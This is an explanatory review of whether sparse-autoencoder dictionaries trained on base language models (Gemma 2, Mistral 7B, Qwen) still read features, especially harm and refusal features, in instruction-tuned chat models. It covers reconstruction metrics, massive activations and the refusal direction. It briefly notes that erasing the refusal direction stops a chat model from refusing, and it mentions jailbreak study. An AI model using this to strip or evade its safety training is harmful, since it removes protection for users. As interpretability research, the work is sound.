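# Whether moral features learned from base language models persist in instruction-tuned chat models

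## Base models, chat models and the dictionaries used to read them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers usually release two versions. The base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large collection of web pages, code and other documents. The chat model is the same network after further training to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline requests its developers consider harmful.

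Web text contains many murders, frauds, apologies and refusals, so a base model can learn about wrongdoing before anyone trains it to behave well. Researchers can identify some of what it has learned as features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to a recognisable subject, such as violence, or an act, such as refusing a request. Whether these features persist in the chat model matters in practice because the best-known public tools for reading Google's Gemma 2 models were mostly built on the base versions, and researchers also apply them to the chat versions. The answer also bears on what safety training does. A chat model might use concepts the base model already had when it declines to explain how to make a bomb, in which case training has linked old concepts to new behaviour. If the concepts have changed or vanished, a tool built on the base model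 may miss important features of the chat model.

### From base model to chat model

*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) describes how the team turned its base model into a chat model, starting with supervised fine-tuning. The base model trains on prompts paired with responses, most of them written by a larger "teacher" model, and learns to produce similar responses. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate reward model, trained on labelled preferences between responses, scores the model's answers, and training adjusts the model's weights towards answers with higher scores. The reward model for Gemma 2 was about ten times the size of the model it scored. Finally, the team averaged the weights of several models from this process. The training data also included examples of hedging and refusal, which the team found useful against hallucination (fluent false statements),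 so not every refusal that Gemma 2 learned concerns harm.

The recipe varies between generations. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation from a large chat model, in which the smaller model learns to match the larger one's probabilities, followed by reinforcement learning. Gemma 2 used distillation at an earlier stage, during pretraining. Its 2B and 9B base models (2 and 9 billion parameters) learned to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token, whereas ordinary pretraining uses only the token that actually came next. They still count as base models because they were trained on ordinary pretraining text.

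For each token, a model carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, and its value at a given layer is called an activation. Fine-tuning changes the weights that compute the vector, so the same sentence can give a different activation in the chat model. The chat model also receives different input. Its text is conversation, while the base model mostly saw documents, and it comes inside a template with special tokens that mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. To separate the effects of the model and the input, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured activations from the base model on web text, from the base model on chat text, and from the chat model on chat text, so that the model changes only between the last two measurements.

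### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in an activation seldom has a clear meaning. Much of the activation does seem to behave like a sum of a few meaningful directions, drawn from a much larger stock, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to learn the stock. Researchers also call it a dictionary. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an encoder turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into a list $f(x)$ of $M$ feature values, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

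$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The error term, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the decoder fails to reconstruct. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and the feature's value is how much of that direction the decoder adds to $\hat{x}$. The encoder determines when the feature is active and how strongly. Fine-tuning could therefore leave a feature's direction usable but change when the encoder activates the feature.

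The function $\sigma$ keeps most values at zero. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$: a score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and any other score becomes zero. Many other dictionaries use TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest scores and zeroes the rest. Galichin and colleagues, for instance, trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 features of which 100 may be active at a time. Gemma Scope's training minimises

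$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the squared error and the second charges a price $\lambda$ for every active feature.

In an invented example, activations have three numbers and a dictionary has three features, named "poisoning", "request for instructions" and "declining". A real dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers. The encoder scores each feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. All biases are zero and all thresholds are 1.5. Someone asks how to poison a neighbour. At some token, the base model's activation is $(4, 2, 1)$ and the chat model's is $(4, 3.6, -0.2)$.

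| Feature | Direction | Base: score → value | Chat: score → value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | (1, 0, 0) | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Request for instructions | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Declining | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 1 → 0 | 3 → 3 |

In the base model, the decoder adds 4 times the first direction to 2 times the second and gets $(4, 1.2, 1.6)$. The error is $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$, which is exactly the "declining" direction that the threshold removed. Its squared length is 1, so training would accept the omission whenever the penalty $\lambda$ is above 1. In the chat model, all three features are active and the reconstruction is exact. A dictionary trained without any chat-model activations can therefore reconstruct the chat model's activation more accurately than the base model's, even though one feature has changed from inactive to strongly active.

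TopK with $K = 2$ would give a different result for the same vectors. It would keep "poisoning" and "request for instructions" in the base model, but "poisoning" and "declining" in the chat model. The request feature still scores 2 in the chat model, and is dropped only because "declining" now scores higher. Some apparent changes in a feature therefore depend on the type of dictionary.

Used this way, the base dictionary is a fixed set of coordinates for comparing two models. *From Weights to Features* (2026), a paper on training a model on one task after another, uses a frozen dictionary the same way. It defines a feature's mean drift as the average size of its change from a reference value, normally its value in the original model. For the single token above, "declining" has drifted by 3 and the other two features have not drifted.

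Feature names are interpretations. Someone reads the passages on which a feature is most active and finds a description that fits. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its newer dictionaries, gives the example of a feature for online scams, which is active on words such as "defrauding" and "Nigerian Prince". This is a harm feature because it is active on harmful content. A refusal feature is one that drives the decision to decline, and a harm feature is not necessarily a refusal feature, or vice versa.

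### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope covers every layer of the two smaller base models but very little of the other models. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at three places in each of those layers: the output of attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens), the output of the feed-forward network (MLP) that follows it, and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries and more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. The total is over 2,000 dictionaries if you count the versions with different levels of sparsity.

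| Models | Layers | Places | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | all 26 | attention, MLP, residual stream | 16,384 and 65,536; up to about 1 million at selected layers |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | all 42 | attention, MLP, residual stream | 16,384 and 131,072; up to about 1 million at selected layers |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 10, 22 and 34 | residual stream | 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 9, 20 and 31 | residual stream | 16,384 and 131,072 |
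| Gemma 3 (Gemma Scope 2), five sizes, base and chat | all | attention, MLP, residual stream | about 16,000 and 256,000; up to about 1 million at four layers |

Lieberum and colleagues trained the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope on pretraining documents rather than real conversations. They took the same kind of documents as for the base dictionaries, put the user marker before each one and the model marker after it, and ran the chat model on the result. They left out the tokens of the user marker, whose activations are much larger than the rest. "Chat dictionary" therefore means only that the activations came from a chat model, and the training text has to be stated separately. That text can determine what a dictionary contains. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that dictionaries for a small Qwen chat model did not represent refusal compactly when trained on web text.

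One reason for the shortage of chat dictionaries is the computing resources needed to make them. Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space to store activations. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, also gives the resources required as the reason to hope that base dictionaries will work for instruction-tuned models. The other reason is that Google thought more chat dictionaries were unnecessary. According to the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, the chat set for Gemma 2 9B, the base dictionaries transfer very well, the chat ones are only marginally better, and the base ones should be sufficient in many cases. That judgement rests on reconstruction tests, which measure the reconstruction error and how much it worsens the model's predictions, but don't examine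 individual harm features.

Some researchers still use base-model dictionaries on chat models. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) intervenes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B using the base-model dictionary for layer 20 with 16,384 features, although Gemma Scope has a chat-model dictionary of the same size for that layer.

Google DeepMind changed its approach with Gemma Scope 2, which it released on 19 December 2025. The release covers Gemma 3 at 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and every dictionary for a base model has a counterpart for the chat model. According to the announcement, the chat dictionaries should help researchers study refusal mechanisms and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), among other things. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made the chat dictionaries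 by fine-tuning the base dictionaries on conversations, with user prompts from two public collections and responses from the Gemma models themselves. The release also includes crosscoders, dictionaries that learn from several sets of activations at once, but these join different layers of one model rather than a base model and its chat version. For the newer Gemma 4, the feature-browsing website Neuronpedia (2026) lists dictionaries that the group Decode Research published in May 2026.

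Fine-tuning the chat dictionary from the base dictionary makes entries easy to compare, because each chat entry starts as a known base entry. But the two entries may then be similar partly because of that starting point. Training the dictionaries independently creates the opposite problem, because they can differ even when the model is the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries with 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random starting weights, shared only 30% of their features. The lack of a match for a base feature in an independently trained chat dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the chat model has lost the concept.

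### The refusal direction, and what "persist" can mean

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) find a direction for refusal without using a dictionary. For each layer and each template token after the instruction, they subtract a chat model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones. From the resulting vectors, they select the one that best stops refusals when erased and best causes them when added, with as little other change as possible. Because the subtraction compares harmful requests with harmless ones, and only the selection step measures refusal, the vector may well mix a harm feature with a refusal feature.

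The claim that a feature persists in the chat model can mean any of four things. The first is that the base dictionary still reconstructs the chat model's activations with a small error. The second is that the feature is still active on the same content, such as a passage about poisoning. The third is that the feature has the same effect on output, so that strengthening it pushes both models towards the same sort of text. The fourth is that the feature is active in the same situations and no new ones. Testing the fourth requires checking where else the feature is active in the chat model, including at the template tokens just before a reply, as well as checking the old passages.

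The "poisoning" feature from the example had the value 4 in both models, so on that prompt it is active on the same content. Its effect could still differ between the models, and neither its direction nor its value would show this. If a researcher strengthened the feature in the middle of a detective story, the base model would write more about arsenic. The chat model might apologise and decline, if safety training has led its later layers to connect poisoning with refusal.

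Suppose instead that fine-tuning weakens the feature's score on that prompt from 4 to 1.4. This is just below the threshold of 1.5, so the value is set to zero and the feature no longer contributes to the reconstruction. In a real dictionary, dozens of other features are active at the same token, so the reconstruction could be only slightly less accurate. The average error over thousands of tokens, most of them unrelated to poison, would barely change.

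It is harder to notice that a feature has become active in new situations, because it may still respond as before in the old ones. A poison feature could stay active on every passage about poison and also become active at the end of any dangerous request, even one that doesn't involve poison. Its content would then have persisted, but the situations that activate it would have changed, and its old label would mislead anyone who used it to interpret the chat model. Galichin and colleagues report similar changes in Gemma 2 2B, where some features from a base model's dictionary become active on harmful instructions after chat tuning. They call this feature drift and take it as a sign that tuning reuses concepts from pretraining. Lieberum and colleagues had guessed that fine-tuning mainly re-weights old features and also adds some new, chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the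 next token.

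## How well base dictionaries rebuild chat activations, and where they fail

Most of the published evidence for using base dictionaries on chat models comes from reconstruction tests. These tests use three measures that often give conflicting results, and a paper's conclusion can depend on which measure is given priority.

### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

L0 is the average number of features active per token. It measures sparsity, but it also affects how to read the other two measures. A dictionary can rebuild an activation more accurately by using more features, so a small error is less impressive if L0 has gone up.

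Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary in the first place. *Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on improving the training of sparse autoencoders, gives the usual formula for $K$ tokens with mean activation $\mu$:

$$1 - \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert x_k - \hat{x}_k \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert x_k - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Explained variance is 100% for a perfect reconstruction, 0% for a dictionary that returns the mean activation for every token, and negative for anything worse. This version divides the squared error by the variance of the activations. *DLM-Scope* instead divides it by their average squared length, without subtracting the mean, which gives a higher score when the mean is far from zero. For example, if the variance is 1, the squared length of the mean is 9 and the squared error is 0.5, the first version gives 50% and the second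 gives 95%. Comparing explained variance within a paper is therefore safer than comparing it between papers.

For loss recovered, the researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction in the middle of the computation, which is called splicing in the dictionary, and lets the remaining layers run. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If $H_{orig}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ the loss with zeros in place of the activation, then loss recovered is

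$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

In the Gemma Scope report, Lieberum and colleagues use "extra loss", the difference $H^* - H_{orig}$, as their main measure. It does not include a zero baseline.

### A worked case from Mistral 7B

In July 2024, researchers trained two dictionaries with about 131,000 features each on the residual stream at layer 16, one for the base model Mistral 7B and one for its chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct. Both used text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. They then spliced each dictionary into the chat model and ran it on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of Pile text. They used no chat formatting and left out a small number of extremely large activations.

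| Dictionary spliced into the chat model | L0 | Loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat dictionary | 101 | 1.78 | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| Base dictionary | 126 | 1.80 | 98.8% | 60.9% |

The untouched chat model had a loss of 1.70, and replacing the activation with zeros raised it to 10.37. For the base dictionary, loss recovered is therefore

$$\frac{1.80 - 10.37}{1.70 - 10.37} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} \approx 98.8\%$$

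The two dictionaries score almost the same on this measure, but it compares them with a very weak baseline. Replacing the activation with zeros gives a loss of 10.37, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 32,000 for the correct token. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the model is doing no better than random guessing. Almost any reconstruction that resembles the original will do far better and score in the nineties. One percentage point of loss recovered corresponds to 0.087 of loss here, so rounding hides the difference between the dictionaries.

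"Nearly identical" describes only the total loss. The base dictionary's extra loss is 0.10 against 0.08, a quarter more. Its mean squared error is 26% larger even though it uses 25% more features, and its explained variance is 8 points lower. The base dictionary is still usable, and the 60.9% of variance it explains in the chat model is not far below the 68.1% it explains in its own base model.

In a much smaller model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, which dictionary does better can even depend on the measure. Splicing the base dictionary into the chat model added 0.24 to the loss, compared with 0.43 for the chat dictionary, but the base dictionary explained 59.2% of the variance, compared with 76.1%. This can happen because an error adds to the loss only as far as it disturbs next-token prediction on the test text, while every error lowers explained variance according to its size, whether or not later layers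 use that part of the activation.

### The tests on Gemma 2 9B

Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies to prompts drawn at random from the data used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier Google model. They then replaced the chat model's residual-stream activations with reconstructions from the base model's dictionaries and, for comparison, from their chat dictionaries. The base dictionaries increased the loss on these replies only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did. This result is the basis for the advice that Gemma Scope's base dictionaries should be sufficient in many cases.

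The base dictionaries also did reasonably well on unexplained variance for the same replies, but the gap between them and the chat dictionaries was wider than the gap in loss. To explain this difference, Lieberum and colleagues guessed that tuning adds chat-specific features with little influence on the next token. A base dictionary that lacked these features would leave more variance unexplained but have nearly the same loss.

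That may well be right, but "little influence on the next token" is an average over replies to a general sample of prompts. A feature for declining dangerous requests would also have little influence on most of those replies, because few of the prompts were dangerous. Lieberum and colleagues suggest testing longer conversations and targeted replies in future work.

Because chat and base activations can differ in overall size, they also tried rescaling the chat activations to the same average size as the base activations before applying the base dictionaries. The dictionaries then used fewer features, but the trade-off between sparsity and error became very slightly worse, so the difference in size doesn't explain the gap. For Gemma 2 2B, which has no chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope, they measured only the base dictionaries' unexplained variance on user prompts, and concluded that these dictionaries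 also transfer well.

### How much comes from the text and how much from the model

Galichin and colleagues made their three measurements, which separate the effect of the text from that of the model, at three depths in each of six models: the smaller and larger versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For each base model, they trained their own dictionaries on 2 billion tokens of web text instead of using Gemma Scope, the public dictionaries for Gemma. Their results therefore describe the general approach and don't test Gemma Scope itself.

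With the base model unchanged, moving from web text to real user conversations added about 5 points of unexplained variance. Switching to the chat model's activations on the same conversations added another 2 to 3 points. Most of the increase therefore came from the different kind of text rather than from chat tuning.

The split depends somewhat on the order of the two steps. Galichin and colleagues measured the model's effect only on conversations. The July 2024 tests on Mistral used only web text, and changing the model alone reduced explained variance by 7 points. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and types of dictionary also differ, but the figure of 2 to 3 points shouldn't be assumed to hold for all chat tuning.

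Galichin and colleagues also trained chat dictionaries on conversations to estimate the best achievable result. The transferred base dictionaries were about 9 points worse. The chat dictionaries were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base dictionaries, so the gap might have been larger with equal training.

The exceptions were the Qwen2.5 models, whose base dictionaries hardly deteriorated at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make the base model more like a chat model. Another possible explanation, discussed below, involves very large activations.

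### Replies and harmful prompts in Gemma 2 2B

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the public Gemma Scope dictionaries on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They trained copies of the base dictionaries for layers 12 to 16 further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They compared the original and chat-adapted versions on web text, on the model's own replies to ordinary instructions, and on harmful prompts in the chat template.

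The table shows the change in loss compared with the untouched model, which had a loss of 0.299 on its replies and 5.646 on the harmful prompts.

| Layer | Replies: base | Replies: chat-adapted | Harmful prompts: base | Harmful prompts: chat-adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +0.125 | +0.032 | −0.011 | +0.146 |
| 13 | +0.165 | +0.036 | −0.083 | +0.073 |
| 14 | +0.179 | +0.029 | −0.146 | +0.031 |
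| 15 | +0.146 | +0.022 | −0.281 | −0.021 |
| 16 | +0.128 | +0.028 | −0.063 | +0.062 |

On replies, the base dictionaries caused about four to seven times as much extra loss as the chat-adapted ones. The difference looks small in loss recovered, which was 0.98 or 0.99 for the base dictionaries and 1.00 for the chat-adapted ones, but larger in token probabilities. Without a dictionary, the model assigned a typical next token of its own reply a probability of about 74%. At layer 14, the base dictionary reduced this to 62% and the chat-adapted dictionary reduced it to 72%.

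Yeo and colleagues did not think the difference mattered for their purposes, because they selected their refusal features on prompts, where the two versions had similar losses. The two were fairly close on web text, and the base version was better at layer 14, but the figures for harmful prompts can't support the same conclusion.

On these prompts, the base dictionaries' loss recovered ranged from 0.96 to 1.10. A score above 1 means that the model predicted the text better with the reconstruction than with its real activations. A reconstruction can't be more accurate than the activations it approximates, so the score no longer measures accuracy. Lieberum and colleagues found the same effect on user prompts with Gemma 2 9B and offer the sensible explanation that chat tuning trains a model to write good replies but not to predict what users will type. The chat model predicts these prompts very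 badly, since its loss of 5.646 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 280 for the correct token.

A distorted activation can easily produce a lower loss than the original. If a base dictionary leaves out something that chat tuning added, such as a signal that the request is dangerous, the later layers may behave more like those of the base model, which learned to predict all kinds of text. The loss then falls because the reconstruction is missing information that a safety researcher would want to see. Nobody has shown that this happened in Gemma, but if it did, it would have raised the loss-recovered score.

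The base dictionary got its highest score, 1.10, at layer 15, where it also moved the loss furthest from the original model's. It moved the loss by 0.281, compared with 0.021 for the chat-adapted dictionary, so choosing the highest score would mean choosing the less faithful dictionary. Two of the scores are also inconsistent with the losses. At layer 12, the base dictionary scores 0.96 even though its loss is slightly below the original model's, and at layer 14, the chat-adapted dictionary scores 1.01 even though its loss is above the original model's. Averaging the ratio prompt by prompt could produce these mismatches, but Yeo and colleagues don't explain them.

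The earlier tests on Qwen1.5 0.5B gave an even starker result. On user prompts, the base dictionary recovered 104% of the loss and the chat model's own dictionary only 78%, although the chat dictionary explained more of the variance (67%, against 55% for the base dictionary). Scores above 100% can also have causes other than chat tuning. In *DLM-Scope*, splicing a dictionary into the early layers of a diffusion language model sometimes lowered the loss of the same model the dictionary came from. Comparing the model's full set of next-token probabilities with and without the dictionary would be a better test of faithfulness, because any departure from the original would then count as an error, even one that improves the prediction.

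### Very large activations

The Mistral figures above exclude activations beyond a certain size. These occurred on only 0.22% of tokens in Mistral 7B Instruct, almost all of them start-of-text markers or newlines. Including them raised the base dictionary's mean squared error from 1,327 to 724,350 and lowered explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2%, but loss recovered fell only from 98.8% to 98.4%. For Qwen1.5 0.5B, explained variance was −160% with the large activations included.

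Such activations are a normal part of how these models work. Delisle and Tan (2026) explain in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that early feed-forward layers write very large values into a few positions of the vector. These values create "attention sinks", tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of what they mean. A small relative error on such a vector is large in absolute terms, and it can spread because many later tokens attend to the sink.

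Chat tuning can change where the large activations occur. In the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B they were all at the start-of-text marker, but in the chat version 71% were at other tokens, all among the first ten. A base dictionary was therefore not trained on activations that large at those positions.

Very large activations can also make a dictionary look better than it is. If most of the variance lies along one direction, a dictionary that gets this direction right will have a high explained variance even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Delisle and Tan trained a dictionary on Qwen2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. When $w_1$ is the share of variance along that direction and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is larger than the reported figure by a factor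 of about

$$\frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

This problem is smaller in Gemma 2. The dominant direction holds 78% of the variance in the 2B model and 70% in the 9B model, so the factors are about 4.6 and 3.3. Delisle and Tan measured a factor of about 2.1 in the published Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

This suggests a second explanation for why Qwen2.5 seemed to transfer so well. Galichin and colleagues excluded the start-of-text marker from training. Delisle and Tan report that leaving out the first position reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share remains at 99.7%. If the same holds for the activations that Galichin and colleagues used, a rise of 7 points in the unexplained variance outside that direction would change the total by only about 0.02 points, and the chart would look flat. Galichin and colleagues' own explanation, that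 Qwen's base models had already seen a lot of conversation, could still be correct. Telling the two explanations apart would require repeating the measurement with the dominant direction removed.

### The failure on Gemma 1 2B

Base dictionaries don't always transfer, even without the very large activations. The clearest failure is the first-generation Gemma 2B, a different model from Gemma 2 2B. In the July 2024 tests, the base dictionary raised the chat model's loss on web text from 3.13 to 10.12. Loss recovered was 25%, and explained variance was −1,499%, which means the reconstruction error was about 16 times the variance of the activations. The chat model's own dictionary raised the loss by only 0.06, so the chat model's activations weren't inherently hard to reconstruct.

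This is probably because the weights of the two Gemma 1 models differ much more than those of other base and chat pairs. It is unclear why Google's tuning changed them so much. The dictionary also failed in the opposite direction, from the chat model to the base model, where it activated almost 7,000 features at a typical token.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, an independent course project, found a similar contrast with other fine-tuned models. Activations from a Mistral 7B model tuned for mathematics had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of the base model (1 means the same direction), and the extra loss from the base dictionary was 0.16, compared with 0.15 in the base model. For a Gemma 1 2B model tuned on Python code, starting from the chat version, the similarity was 0.67 and the extra loss was 4.21, compared with 0.51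 in the base model.

The project's suggestion to compare the base and chat models' activations first is practical, because the comparison is quick and needs no new dictionary. It can help predict whether a base dictionary will work, but results from two models aren't enough to establish a threshold.

The failure of the first Gemma generation doesn't carry over to the second. The results from Lieberum and colleagues and from Yeo and colleagues all concern Gemma 2, and none shows a loss recovered anywhere near as low as 25%. The earlier failure is still a reason to test each new pair of base and chat models, including pairs from the same company.

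### Conversations and refusals

Activations on conversations are harder to reconstruct than activations on web text, even for a dictionary trained on the chat model. The July 2024 tests included replies by Mistral 7B Instruct to about 50 ordinary instructions. On these replies the chat dictionary explained 54.4% of the variance, down from 69.2% on web text, and the base dictionary explained 49.7%, down from 60.9%. The gap between the two dictionaries narrowed from about 8 points to about 5. Since both were trained on the Pile, the unfamiliar text seems to have hurt reconstruction more than the unfamiliar model did, as in the experiments by Galichin and colleagues.

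The results on these replies also show that loss recovered can be misleading when measured against a zero baseline. Splicing in the base dictionary lowered the probability Mistral gave a typical token of its own reply from about 85% to 61%, yet loss recovered was 97.4%.

There is less evidence about refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a base dictionary to the chat version of Qwen3 1.7B, on 549 cases in which the model refused or answered wrongly. The dictionary comes from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection that covers seven Qwen models, six of them in their base version. The dictionary explained only about 50% of the variance in the chat model's activations. Because this is so low, the paper calls the transfer marginal and relies on interventions to validate its features. The figure doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from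 chat tuning and how much from the layer or the kind of text.

An earlier check in the same work gave 82%, but it turned out to have used activations from several layers before the one the dictionary was made for. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't prove that the researcher attached the dictionary to the right layer.

### Repairing a dictionary with further training

Most of the damage is cheap to repair. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the researchers took the base dictionary and continued training it on 5 million tokens' worth of the chat model's activations. Training the chat dictionary from scratch had taken 800 million. These measurements include the very large activations:

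| Dictionary on Mistral 7B Instruct | Tokens of chat-model training | L0 | Extra loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base, trained further | 5 million | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Chat, from scratch | 800 million | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

With less than 1% of the training, the repaired dictionary recovered most of the lost reconstruction quality and used fewer features than either of the others. On Qwen1.5 0.5B, the repair took only 2.5 million tokens. The repaired dictionary explained 74.2% of the variance, compared with 76.2% for the one trained from scratch, and caused slightly less extra loss. The researchers didn't try this on Gemma 1 2B, so it is unknown whether further training could also repair a dictionary that fails completely.

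The small amount of training needed suggests that most of the base dictionary was still usable. If chat tuning had replaced all the model's features, 5 million tokens would hardly have been enough to learn 131,000 new ones. But the training was on web text, and the researchers did not check whether the repaired dictionary's features were as easy to interpret as those of a new one. Further training can also change what a feature responds to, so anyone reusing an old label for a harm feature should check that it still fits.

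The choice of text for the further training also matters. Yeo and colleagues used conversations, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope 2, and got the large improvement on replies described above and a more faithful reconstruction of the refusal direction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains dictionaries directly on the chat versions of Qwen3, but uses FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. This removes the mismatch between models but not the mismatch in text, which was the larger of the two in most of these experiments.

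### What averages can show about rare features

A low average error rules out a failure like Gemma 1's and means that the dictionary can still use the directions that account for most of the activity on common text. Features for grammar, topics and programming languages are active all the time, so a dictionary that had lost many of them would have a high average error.

Features for murder, fraud or refusal are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active at one token in 10,000 and accounts for a fifth of the variance at those tokens. If the base dictionary lost it completely in the chat model, total unexplained variance would rise by 0.002 percentage points. The 2 to 3 points that Galichin and colleagues attribute to the change of model could therefore consist of more than a thousand such losses. They could equally come from a slightly worse fit at every token with no feature lost, and the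 average would be the same.

Loss on replies can also hide damage to refusals. Researchers measure it by giving the model a reply it wrote earlier and recording the probability it assigns to each token, given the ones before. Suppose the untouched model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 95%, and splicing in the dictionary lowers this to 50%. The extra loss at that token is 0.64, but averaged over a reply of 256 tokens it is only 0.0025. The remaining tokens are easy to predict because the model is reading a refusal already under way. If the model wrote its own replies with the dictionary spliced in, it might comply with half of the dangerous requests.

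The replies in the Gemma 2 tests answered a general sample of prompts in one case and ordinary instructions in the other. For harmful prompts, Yeo and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the prompt, not how well it predicted its refusal.

Poor average reconstruction doesn't show that every feature failed, either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* compared about 1,000 ordinary features one by one in the Gemma 1 2B model tuned on Python, where reconstruction had failed completely. About 10% were still active on much the same tokens as in the base model, with a correlation above 0.8. The paper cautions that this might be noise, and nobody looked at what these features meant, but a harm feature could in principle be among them.

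Measuring the error at the tokens where a refusal begins would give more relevant evidence. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features are most active on the template tokens at the end of a prompt, just before the reply. The direction of the error also matters. An error of the same size could be spread thinly over hundreds of unrelated features, or it could lie entirely along the "declining" direction, as it did for the base model in the earlier example with three features. Explained variance would be the same in both cases, but the dictionary would have missed the refusal only in the second.

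## Whether a base dictionary can express the refusal direction

Average error can hide the loss of a rare feature, so a more demanding test is to check whether a dictionary can express one specific thing that it should be able to express. The refusal direction suits this test well because researchers can compute it without a dictionary, which gives them a known target to compare against. It also matters for safety, since erasing it stops a chat model from refusing. A dictionary does well if a few features with sensible meanings add up to something close to the direction.

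### Passing a direction through a dictionary

The obvious method, giving the refusal direction to the encoder as though it were an ordinary activation, produces misleading results. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, using the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 14. They tested a direction for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, which is a difference between mean activations, like the refusal direction. The most active feature had a value of 95 on this direction and 89 on a vector of zeros. Most of the result therefore came from the encoder's bias, because the difference between two activations is much shorter than an activation.

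Lengthening the direction doesn't solve the problem. Activations share a large component across prompts, which the encoder's bias offsets. The direction is the difference between two means, so it lacks this component, and rescaling can't restore it. The encoder also can't give features negative values. About half of the features active on the corrigibility prompts were more active on the prompts without the behaviour, so they need negative values in the direction, but the encoder can only give them zero.

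The alternative is to reconstruct the activations first and subtract afterwards. If $\bar{f}$ is the mean list of feature values for a set of prompts, the reconstructed refusal direction is

$$\hat{r} = W_{dec}\,(\bar{f}_{harmful} - \bar{f}_{harmless})$$

The encoder then sees only real activations, and a feature that is more active on harmless prompts gets a negative weight. Mayne and colleagues propose this method too, but warn that it needs two reconstructions, each with its own error. Some of that error cancels out, however. The difference between the true direction $r$ and the reconstructed one is

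$$r - \hat{r} = \bar{\varepsilon}_{harmful} - \bar{\varepsilon}_{harmless}$$

where $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the mean error for each set of prompts. If a dictionary makes the same error on every prompt, its explained variance suffers but its refusal direction doesn't. The test therefore measures only what the dictionary gets wrong about the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

### Base or chat model, web or chat text

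*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* applies this method to Qwen1.5 0.5B. The researchers trained four dictionaries of 32,768 features each on the residual stream at layer 13 of 24, one for each combination of model (base or chat) and dataset (web text from the Pile or conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M). All four had the same settings and 400 million tokens of training text in the chat template, so even the Pile documents were formatted as user messages.

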